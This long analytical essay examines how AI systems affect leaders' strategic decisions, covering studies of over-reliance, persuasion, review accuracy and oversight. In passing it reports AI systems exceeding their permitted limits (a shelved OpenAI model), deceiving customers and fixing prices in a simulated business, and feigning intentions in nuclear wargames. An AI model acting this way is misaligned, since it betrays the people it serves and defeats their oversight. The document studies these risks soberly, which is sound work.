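Suppose ten hospital groups around the world have faced a choice really like the board's. The directors might think of three of them, with no false matches. A model might find nine, along with nine others that only look similar. The board would know of more relevant cases, but it would have to work out which half of the list to ignore. To do that, the directors would need to know about roads, staff and funding in places they have never visited, so the longer list helps only if someone has time to check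 it.

Simulations can make strategic work easier to verify. Allen and McDonald (2026) built a test in which a model runs a simulated business, makes moves it cannot undo, and receives late or noisy feedback. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde report that models beat human decision-makers in simulations of this kind, where the rules set the value of each result.

In Allen and McDonald's test, newer models did much better overall than older ones, but the most advanced had become worse at managing uncertainty. An organisation that upgrades its system therefore can't assume that every part of its strategic work will improve. The test was a simulation that left out politics, ethics and true competition among several firms, and the models could not use tools or act on their own, as later systems do.

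In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in international crises. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and sometimes signalled one intention while planning another. In 95 per cent of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model gave in, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply under a deadline.

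The models did strategic work well, if the standard is reading an opponent. But the games also required judgement, because each model had to weigh defeat against nuclear war for itself before choosing a move.

The 95 per cent comes from models playing a fictional game against each other, so it isn't the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. People also take risks in games that they would avoid in life. Payne had no human players under the same rules, so the games can't show that the models were more aggressive than generals or ministers would have been. GPT-5.2's behaviour near a deadline is a more useful warning, because it suggests that a system that seems cautious in unhurried tests may act differently under pressure. Stronger models than all three have since appeared and would need their own tests.

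### Whether the system pursues the aims it is given

Good results are of little use to a leader if the system gets them by going beyond the limits she set. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. The Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* attributes the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do.

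Exceeding its authority is a different failing in a system from giving bad advice. If the system that moves nurses between the hospital group's clinics sometimes finds a way to exceed its budget, the limit no longer protects the board, and the case for delegating to the system fails even if most of its staffing decisions are excellent. A more capable system might also do more harm when it exceeds its authority, because it would be better at getting around obstacles.

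The evidence is also limited because it comes from press accounts of internal tests that outsiders cannot inspect, and the tests were not about setting an organisation's strategy. A system that exceeds its permissions does not necessarily have aims of its own. It may be too eager to finish the task, as some employees are. Tighter access controls might contain an overeager system, but they would be less reassuring if the system were working against its owners. In either case, the company that knew the model best was not willing to release it on the strength of its abilities.

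A system can also follow its instructions too literally. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, told Claude Opus 4.6 to run a simulated vending business for a year and do whatever it took to maximise its final bank balance. In early 2026 the company reported that the model had made more money than any earlier model, but had also promised a customer a refund that it never sent and, in a version with competitors, arranged to fix prices. An owner who looked only at the balance would have missed this misconduct and judged the model an excellent manager.

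Neither fault would show up in a ranking of Kickstarter projects or in an investor's rating of a business plan. In a forecasting test, the system gives an answer but has no budget to exceed and no customers to cheat. So a board that wants to delegate to the system, rather than just take its advice, needs tests in which the system has opportunities and some reason to break the rules.

### What no study has measured

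In almost all of this research, people had already chosen the problem for the AI system. Entrepreneurs described what their businesses were for, researchers supplied the pairs of strategies, and Kenyan owners decided what to ask. Claude was given a shop to run and did not have to work out whether Anthropic needed one. These studies therefore provide little evidence of how well a system would notice that the hospital board was asking the wrong question, and noticing such mistakes is a large part of orientation.

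The outcomes also came quickly. Kickstarter projects finish within weeks, and the Kenyan trial lasted about half a year. That is long enough to see whether a price cut loses money, but not whether a new direction was wise. The group that closes its clinics might look successful for three years while its costs fall, and then find that sick people are reaching the city hospital too late for treatment. Csaszar and colleagues point out that some results never appear because nobody follows the strategy, so a board that keeps the clinics will not find out what closing them would have done.

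A much larger and longer version of the Kenyan trial could get round this. Researchers could randomly assign some organisations to follow an AI system's choice of direction and others to follow their leaders' choice, then compare them after ten years. They would have to report several results separately, such as deaths, journeys and debts, because organisations disagree about how much each one matters. Few boards would agree to take part, and those that did might be unusually desperate or enthusiastic about technology.

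AI systems are also changing faster than such a trial could finish. If the researchers in Kenya had set out in 2023 to measure results over ten years, they would be reporting on GPT-4 in 2033.

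## What relying on AI advice does to leaders' judgement

A system that usually gives good advice will still sometimes be wrong, and the board depends on its directors to notice. Suppose the hospital group's system forecasts that most rural nurses would move to the city if their clinics closed, but the head nurse has told the board that most would retire instead. If she is right and the directors plan around the system's forecast, they have over-relied on it.

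*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude. A director can distrust the system and still use its forecast because the meeting starts in ten minutes. One common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking other evidence, in this case what the head nurse said.

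### Why people accept wrong answers

Language models write just as fluently when they are wrong. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, they often state invented facts with confidence and agree too readily with what the user already believes. This is partly because the people who rate a model's answers during training often prefer confident-sounding ones, correct or not. Lawyers once submitted a court brief that cited six cases a language model had made up. They had the skill to catch the mistake, since lawyers know how to look up a case.

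Leaders also have little time for checking. In October 2026 the consultancy McKinsey argued that AI now produces analysis faster than executives can review it. The Tribune repeats McKinsey's example of a strategy team that cut five weeks of financial analysis to less than two days. Executives may then need extra time to understand the assumptions behind the figures, and if they don't take it, they are approving the figures on trust. Futurism describes a study by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft in which office workers who trusted AI's accuracy tended to think less critically, though people who think less critically may also be quicker to trust AI.

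A leader may doubt her own view when a system disagrees with it. That is sensible if the system has a good record on the question. But people are poor at predicting how well a language model will do on one subject from its success on another, so a director who has seen it produce good nursing rotas may defer to it on a merger.

Finally, relying on a system can make its later mistakes harder to catch. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosis without it. Similarly, a director who has stopped making her own forecasts has nothing to check the system's forecasts against. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that some lost skills matter little. Owning a calculator can make people slower at mental arithmetic, but the calculator is almost never wrong. Language models are less reliable,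 and they might weaken the reasoning people need to check them.

### Measuring over-reliance

Researchers often ask people for a first answer, show them some advice and see whether they change their minds. When the answer is a number, they can calculate the "weight of advice":

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a director expects 10 nurses to resign, the system forecasts 30, and she settles on 25. She has moved three-quarters of the way towards the system's forecast, so the weight is 15/20, or 0.75.

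Whether that is too far depends on who is usually closer to the truth. If neither of them errs consistently in one direction and their errors are independent, the best weight is

*σ*₁²/(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²),

where *σ*₁ is the typical size of her errors and *σ*₂ the typical size of the system's. If hers are twice as large, the best weight is 0.8, and by moving only 0.75 she has relied on the system slightly too little.

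A change of mind is therefore not by itself evidence of over-reliance. Researchers also have to know that the advice was wrong, and the surest method is to plant errors in it and count how many people accept them. This works for questions with a known answer, but it would be hard to plant an error in a five-year strategy because nobody can prove which strategy was correct.

Another difficulty, Ibrahim and colleagues point out, is that people now talk with language models instead of receiving a single recommendation. A director might discuss the clinics with a chatbot for an hour, reject its advice to close them, and still adopt its description of the problem. She would have delegated some of her orientation to it, but a count of accepted recommendations would not show this.

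### Puzzles with planted errors

Shaw and Nave gave 359 people in a university laboratory seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and the solver has to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. The right answer is five minutes, but many people answer 100. A third of the participants worked alone. The rest could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short, confident explanation.

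In a study by Shaw and Nave, participants who could consult an AI assistant did so on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they accepted its answer about 80 per cent of the time. People who worked alone got 46 per cent of the puzzles right, while those with the assistant got 71 per cent right when it was correct and 32 per cent when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with hardly any scrutiny, which they distinguish from deliberately handing a task to a tool such as a calculator.

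The 80 per cent figure overstates the harm, because the wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway. A better measure is the fall in accuracy, from 46 per cent without the assistant to 32 per cent with it.

The same figures show how accurate the assistant must be to help. If it is right with probability *p*, people who use it as these participants did would get 71*p* + 32(1 − *p*) per cent of the puzzles right, which exceeds 46 per cent once *p* is above about 0.36. In the experiment the assistant was right about half the time, so people who had it did slightly better overall than people without it, even though they accepted most of its mistakes.

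The assistant's effect on confidence is harder to defend. People who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. Those who had received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. A director who is too sure that the nurses will move to the city will see no need to ask them.

In two further experiments, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Others earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows the share of correct answers. The columns for the assistant include only people who consulted it at least twice.

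| Conditions | Without the assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 71% | 12% |
| No payment or feedback | 42% | 77% | 27% |
| Payment and feedback | 64% | 85% | 41% |

People in a hurry did much better with an assistant that gave correct advice than people with unlimited time and no assistant, but they got almost everything wrong when the advice was wrong. So a commander with ten minutes to decide has more to gain from a good system than a commander with more time, but has little chance of noticing if the system is bad.

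With payment and feedback, people rejected 42 per cent of wrong answers, up from 20 per cent, but they still accepted more than half. The experiment combined the two, so it can't show which helped. Leaders have plenty of reasons to want the right answer, but they rarely get feedback within seconds.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as important for anyone who manages people, but the participants were laboratory volunteers and online workers solving short puzzles for little money. Participants who trusted AI more accepted more of its wrong answers, while those who enjoy hard thinking or did well on a reasoning test accepted fewer. Chief executives may differ from the average participant in all these respects.

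### Executives forecast a share price

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article, describes an experiment with nearly 300 executives and managers. They were shown the recent share price of the chip-maker Nvidia and asked to predict it a month ahead. Half could then put questions to ChatGPT, while the other half discussed the share with one another. Afterwards, everyone could revise their forecast.

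The managers who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious and forecast better. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), the researchers chose Nvidia because its price had risen sharply.

The accuracy result is hard to generalise because it comes from forecasts of a single share. Whether an optimistic forecast proves accurate depends on how that share performs, so the same managers might have beaten their peers in a better month. The rise in confidence does not depend on the share's performance, and it agrees with Shaw and Nave's findings. The experiment also compared using ChatGPT with talking to peers, so some of the difference may come from the effects of conversation. A manager who hears three colleagues name three different prices learns how uncertain the forecast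 is. A board that consults a system instead of arguing loses that information, even if the system's forecast is no worse than its own.

### Citizens identify aircraft

In 2003, the automated tracking of the American Patriot missile system contributed to two accidents that killed three people, partly because its operators habitually left it on its automatic settings. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in a security task to find out who is most likely to go along with such a system.

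The researchers recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers described its source as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

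The people least familiar with AI changed their answer after an algorithm's recommendation 19 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 29 per cent among the moderately familiar and fell to 22 per cent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, while people who know a little overestimate how well they understand it. People who had failed all five practice rounds, and so had reason to doubt themselves, changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

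Participants did not consistently prefer machines. A well-tested human analyst persuaded them to change their answers more often than a well-tested algorithm did, and the algorithm was more persuasive only when both were still in testing. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the recommendation was often right. On average, people got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so many of them had little judgement to set aside when they followed the recommendation.

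Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public on the grounds that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel. That is reasonable, but it means the study provides little evidence about how a minister chooses a campaign. The curve is more useful for leaders, many of whom have probably used AI often enough to feel at home with it without learning where it fails. A Lancaster University study, which ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* summarises, points to a related risk. When people tried to tell real faces from artificial ones, those with a more positive view of AI did worse, but only if they had received guidance from AI.

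### Persuasion

In all of these experiments, the system offered an answer that people accepted or rejected, but a system can also argue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from June that has since been revised, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

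The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had picked the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

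The systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since received extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people changed their views, and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. People could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. A board that receives a forty-page paper from an AI system may therefore be impressed by how many figures it contains, and a director who knows two relevant facts about the villages could be right and still lose the argument.

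In a fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude increased it by about 21 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This would not help the hospital board, which votes on the day and cannot reopen a clinic just because its members have moved back toward their earlier opinions.

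But the researchers had told the systems to persuade, whereas a board wants its adviser to inform it. The results apply most directly when someone else influences the instructions, such as a vendor, or a chief executive who asks the system to argue for a plan she has already chosen. The participants were also online volunteers with no responsibility for British policy. The systems' lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0, so directors might be harder to persuade on a subject they know well.

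### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of relying on algorithms too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. People forgave a human more easily for the same errors. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". Jennifer Logg and colleagues later found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's in structured tasks, so the aversion seems to depend partly on whether people have seen the algorithm fail.

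Any strategic adviser, human or machine, will eventually make a visible mistake. A board that drops its AI system after one bad forecast may go back to its own forecasts, which were worse. Directors are not wrong to follow a better adviser, even when its advice turns out to be wrong, unless they ignored evidence that the particular answer was bad, such as the head nurse's warning.

This also limits what the experiments can show about leaders. When researchers plant errors in half of a system's answers, they learn how people respond to an unreliable system that looks reliable, but not how often a real board's system is wrong or whether the board would do better to trust it less.

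Very little research observes leaders at work. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that evidence about over-reliance on language models in practice is generally lacking, and that the known harms are often isolated cases. They blame this partly on poor measures and argue that waiting for better evidence would be risky. They may be right, but a lack of good measurements isn't evidence that the problem is common. Leaders could be more or less prone to over-reliance than the participants in these experiments. They have staff who can check the advice and colleagues who disagree, but they also have less time, and their staff may hesitate to contradict them.

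### What executives say about themselves

Surveys reach real leaders, but they record only what the leaders say. In a poll of British leaders for the software company Confluent, reported by ITPro, 62 per cent said they used AI to make most of their decisions, and 46 per cent said they relied on it more than on their colleagues' advice. Seventy per cent said they second-guessed their own judgement when AI disagreed with them.

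Confluent sells software that feeds companies' systems with live data. In the same poll, 91 per cent of the leaders said they would feel more confident using AI if it had live data, so the company has an interest in portraying leaders as dependent on AI and in need of better inputs. The phrase "using AI to make a decision" is also vague, since it could mean looking up a fact or letting a system choose. And sensible leaders second-guess themselves when a competent adviser disagrees. The poll would be more informative if it had recorded how many leaders then changed their minds, and whether they were right to.

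A survey by Capgemini, a consultancy that sells AI services, found much lower use. Of 500 top executives at companies with revenues above 10 billion dollars, one in six actively used AI in strategic decisions in 2025, according to State of AI's *AI-Augmented Executive Decision-Making*. Both surveys could be accurate, because most of a leader's decisions are not strategic.

Sabah's *Üst düzey yöneticiler yapay zekaya neden kendilerinden daha çok güveniyor?*, citing Axios, reports on an August 2026 survey of 5,002 American workers by Charter, a workplace media and research company. In the survey, 32.8 per cent of senior executives said they trusted AI over their own judgement on critical decisions, compared with 16.3 per cent of non-managers. Brian Elliott, one of the researchers, thinks that executives are under pressure to answer many questions at once, and that AI lets them look quick and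 confident without knowing the details.

WalkMe found a wider gap among 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries. According to Dallas Express' *Executives Love AI, Workers Don’t* (2026), 61 per cent of executives but only 9 per cent of workers trusted AI with complex, business-critical decisions. WalkMe sells software that helps employees use their employers' other software, including AI tools they might otherwise avoid.

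The gap may have innocent causes. Executives often have to decide matters outside their expertise, where AI's answer may well be better than their own, while a nurse asked about AI may be thinking of work she knows thoroughly. But if the gap is real, the people with the authority to act on a system's advice are the least inclined to question it. The staff who could tell them where the system is wrong already distrust it, so an executive might dismiss their objections as dislike of the technology.

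### Learning to judge

Nearly everyone on a board today learned to make decisions without AI. McKinsey argues that their successors may not learn as well. According to The Tribune, McKinsey holds that employees develop judgement through practical experience, feedback and repeated problem-solving. Companies that give this work to AI without training people in some other way could end up with fewer capable strategy leaders.

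In the hospital group, for example, a junior planner might spend three years forecasting visits to the clinics. She expects a new road to bring more patients, finds that patients use it to go to the city instead, and remembers this when she is a director. If her successor only passes on the system's forecasts, he may reach the board without ever having to explain a mistake of his own.

There is little evidence that handing work to AI stops beginners from developing judgement. McKinsey's example of the five-week analysis shows that AI can remove the work, but not that the people who used to do it now learn less. The endoscopy research is more relevant, but it concerns trained doctors who lost some of their skill, not beginners who failed to acquire it. Examining the bowel is also a narrower skill than choosing a strategic direction. McKinsey also sells strategic advice, so the view that companies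 must protect human judgement suits its business.

Some of the lost work may have taught very little. Licklider found that he spent most of his "thinking" time on clerical preparation. A junior planner spared that work could study twenty past closures in the time one used to take. It is uncertain whether people learn much from AI in this way. Hackenburg and colleagues had 43 of their debaters spend eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI system would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters then used more facts but became only one point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. But they were already experts, and beginners might gain more.

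A company could test McKinsey's claim by having some of its new analysts make their own forecasts before seeing the system's, and later comparing how well they and the other new analysts handle an unfamiliar problem without help. Studying today's leaders would not settle it, because they did their own analysis when they were junior.

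## Whether a leader who approves AI advice still decides

Suppose the hospital board reads its AI system's plan to close the clinics, asks a few questions and approves it. The directors had decision authority, since they could have refused. They used it only if they would have rejected a bad plan. If they would have approved a bad plan too, their vote made no difference, and the system had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

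The number of approvals can't show whether a leader who approves AI advice still decides, because a leader who studies every plan and finds nothing wrong approves just as many as one who never reads them. Telling the two apart requires measuring how often they catch bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

### When review improves a decision

Suppose a system's advice is right with probability *a*. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct advice. Her review changes the accuracy of the final decisions by

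(1 − *a*)*c* − *af*.

If the system is right 80 per cent of the time, and a leader corrects 30 per cent of its errors but overturns 10 per cent of its correct advice, accuracy falls from 80 to 78 per cent. If she overturns only 5 per cent of the correct advice, accuracy rises to 82 per cent. Correct advice is four times as common as wrong advice here, so overturning a small share of it can cancel out the benefit of correcting a much larger share of the errors.

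Rearranging the formula shows that review helps only when *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the system is right 80 per cent of the time, the reviewer's *c* must be more than four times her *f*. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, *c* must be more than nineteen times *f*. A reviewer who improves decisions today could therefore make them worse after an upgrade to the system, even if her *c* and *f* stay the same.

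The formula gives every mistake the same weight, but a board would not. When accuracy falls to 78 per cent, the reviewer corrects six errors in every hundred decisions and spoils eight good ones. If each corrected error would have cost 5 million and each spoiled decision costs 1 million, she saves the group a net 22 million. The board should keep her unless the delay from her review costs more than that.

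The formula also doesn't apply to choices with no right answer. A director who rejects the closures because she thinks they would break the group's promise to the towns is neither correcting an error nor making one. She might also ask about mobile clinics instead of choosing between closing the clinics and keeping them. The formula counts only acceptances and rejections, so it leaves out her search for other options, which is closer to orientation than ruling on the advice is.

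### People and AI systems together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 on how well people do with AI advice. In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the system's input, as a board does.

The differences are given as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average results by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). Where people were better than the system, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but where the system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone (*g* = −0.54).

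An earlier study illustrates the split. The AI system was equally accurate at recognising birds and spotting fake hotel reviews, but people were much better at recognising birds.

| Share of correct answers | Fake hotel reviews | Birds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% | 68% |
| People with AI advice | 69% | 90% | 79.5% |

To raise accuracy from 73 to 90 per cent, people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the system's mistakes about birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, unlike people who are bad at it. If so, a board's review is most useful on questions the directors can answer better than the system, such as what a particular town will accept.

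Comparing a combination with the better performer is a hard test, because the researchers learned which was better from the results, while a board often has to choose beforehand. Across these two tasks, people with AI advice did better on average than someone who always trusted the system or always trusted people. They also beat the 77 per cent average that someone would have got by picking the better performer for each task. Two tasks are little evidence, but they show why a board that doesn't know whether people or the system will do better might sensibly combine the two.

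Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI and found the same pattern in 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). This shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI system working alone, so most of them didn't test whether the person added anything.

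AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some figures may be wrong. In the analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a board could contribute more by setting the weights on lives and journeys than by inspecting a finished plan.

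The closest of these experiments to strategic work involved consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. In a debate that Csaszar and colleagues published, Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School reports that consultants with GPT-4 did 40 per cent better on tasks within its abilities and 20 per cent worse on tasks beyond them. Newer models can do more, but a leader still needs to know whether her task is within the model's abilities, and the advice looks much the same either way.

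### Oversight that people cannot perform

Many governments have responded to worries about algorithms by requiring human oversight. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that most evidence suggests people can't do what these rules expect of them. They don't reliably catch an algorithm's errors or biases, or recognise when a case needs an exception.

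Green thinks such rules can be worse than having none, because they make an agency feel safe adopting a flawed system and let the vendor and the officials who chose it blame the human reviewer when it causes harm. He would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have a say.

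Green's evidence supports his demand that agencies test their own oversight, but it doesn't rule out oversight in general, since the bird experiment shows that people can sometimes review a system well. Testing takes time, though, and an agency that delays a good algorithm to do it may leave people with worse decisions by officials nobody has tested either.

A reviewer can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares a human operator in this position to the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame and so protecting the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used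 to automation had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Public accounts then focused on the pilots' errors.

In the hospital group, the person most at risk of becoming a crumple zone is probably a planning manager who must approve dozens of the system's recommendations a week. The directors fit Elish's description less well because they have more control over the result. They set the manager's workload and chose the system, and they could have bought another or none. A reviewer who had the time, information and power to stop a bad plan but didn't read it isn't a crumple zone either, because she deserves some of the blame.

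Earlier arguments about the responsibility gap concerned whether anyone could rightly answer for a machine's decision. Elish worries that people will too easily find someone to blame, and that it will be the wrong person.

### How advice loses its conditions

A leader may be unable to review advice because its conditions and uncertainty were lost before it reached her. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes how a recommendation can go wrong even when everyone who handles it does a competent job. An analyst reports with moderate confidence that option A is best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. After a few rounds of summarising, the executive reads only that option A is optimal.

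Hill calls this loss "qualification attrition". It weakens or removes the assumptions, doubts and objections that determine whether a commitment is justified. The result is a "formation–authorisation gap" between what an executive would need to know to commit the organisation and what she can find, understand and challenge when she authorises the decision.

The gap can grow quickly as a report is summarised. Suppose the hospital's planner writes that closing the clinics will save money only if the city hospital can recruit twelve surgeons. Her report then becomes an AI summary, a departmental paper, a briefing and finally a slide. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of preserving the condition, the board has only a 41 per cent chance of seeing it. The directors could ask good questions about the slide and still not learn that the savings depend on recruiting the surgeons.

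Shortening a report does not have to cause this, since a single page can still include the condition about the surgeons. The condition can also be hard to find in a two-hundred-page report. Hill acknowledges that long chains of summaries existed before AI, but he expects generative AI to make the problem worse by producing more versions, faster, each of which looks complete.

Options can disappear in the same way. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that military decision-support systems can narrow the choices people think they have before human review begins. They define meaningful involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's output, either at the time of the decision or earlier, during the system's design. Their essay doesn't measure the narrowing, but the hospital example shows how it could happen. If the system leaves the mobile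 clinics off its list, choosing carefully from that list won't restore them.

Hill's theory is untested. He says it adds nothing if, given analysis of the same quality, executives who receive a recommendation without its qualifications take no greater risks than those who receive it with them. Researchers could trace the drafts of a recommendation to see which conditions disappear, then ask the executives who approved it what it depended on. A board could already ask its chair to name the two or three assumptions that would change the decision if they failed. If she can't, she approved only the recommendation's wording.

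The leader doesn't need to follow every calculation. As Hill allows, she also doesn't need to approve each decision of a type for which the board has already set the objectives and limits.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is for directors to write down their own view before they see the system's. They can then look harder where the two disagree, and over time they can use the record to estimate *a*, *c* and *f* for routine forecasts. But this doesn't stop people from abandoning a good view. The executives who consulted ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price had already committed to a number, and their forecasts still got worse.

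A stricter version makes people reason before they get the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which included asking people for their own decision first, making them wait for the advice, and showing it only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did but, as Hill notes, people rated them less favourably. A board that finds such a procedure tiresome may drop it, especially in a busy month, when it is most needed.

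Such measures can also make people reject more good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, meaning whether people accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. Interventions improved it in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so there is little evidence about experienced directors. However, experience does not guarantee that people will reject bad advice. Hill cites an experiment in which physicians at different levels of expertise followed inaccurate advice about chest X-rays.

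Explanations are popular, but the evidence that they help is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, they made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, while in the 2026 analysis, they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations directly by asking 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict. Some people also read an explanation of the verdict, others read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the rest read neither.

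People accepted 73 per cent of the correct verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones, and the explanations made no reliable difference. However, the explanations reduced the share of people who opened all the documents from 83 per cent to between 55 and 57 per cent. People liked the explanations, and some used them to spot faulty reasoning, but others apparently read them instead of the evidence.

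The participants rejected 64 per cent of the wrong verdicts and 27 per cent of the right ones. If every rejection had reversed the verdict, then by the formula their review would have improved any system that was right less than about 70 per cent of the time and worsened any that was right more often. In the experiment, however, rejecting a verdict meant doing more research, which takes time but doesn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. A board may therefore do better to send doubtful advice back than to overrule it.

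Another practical lesson is to put the evidence beside the advice. Warren and colleagues placed two documents next to the verdict, and nearly two-thirds of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked them. A board paper could likewise print the nurses' own answers about moving to the city beside the system's forecast. Numbers need care, though, because some participants trusted a document more because it contained statistics, without knowing where they came from.

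According to Csaszar and colleagues, the sociologist James Evans thinks AI will do strategy well only if it exposes productive disagreement within an organisation, because strategy needs several perspectives rather than a single recommendation. For example, a system might read what each hospital director has written and find that two who both favour closure expect it to have opposite effects on recruitment, a disagreement they would not have noticed when they voted together.

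Disagreement may also carry information about the options. In the debate on AI and strategy, Teppo Felin cites Gius (2025), who found that start-ups that divided the judges were the most likely to succeed. A system that averages opinions into one score would hide that disagreement. But judges may disagree about a start-up because its idea is unusual and the possible reward is large. That may not apply to a decision such as closing a clinic, where disagreement may simply mean that someone has the facts wrong.

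A writer in Small Wars Journal (2026) proposes something similar for military planners, with AI as a "Chief Skeptic" that challenges a group's assumptions. The article opens with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after managers told engineers to put on their "management hats". The example also shows the limits of the remedy, because the engineers had already objected to launching in the cold and their managers overruled them. An AI could have added another objection, but it could not have made the managers heed it.

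Objections that an AI invents differ from those it finds among the staff. If the same model writes both the plan and the criticism, both may have the same blind spot, so Hill expects more from challengers with their own evidence. An AI critic could also win an argument with false claims, since people are poor at spotting them. So far, the case for AI-generated dissent rests more on argument than on trials with real boards. A trial could compare AI-generated dissent with asking the head nurse, which costs less.

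### What European law requires

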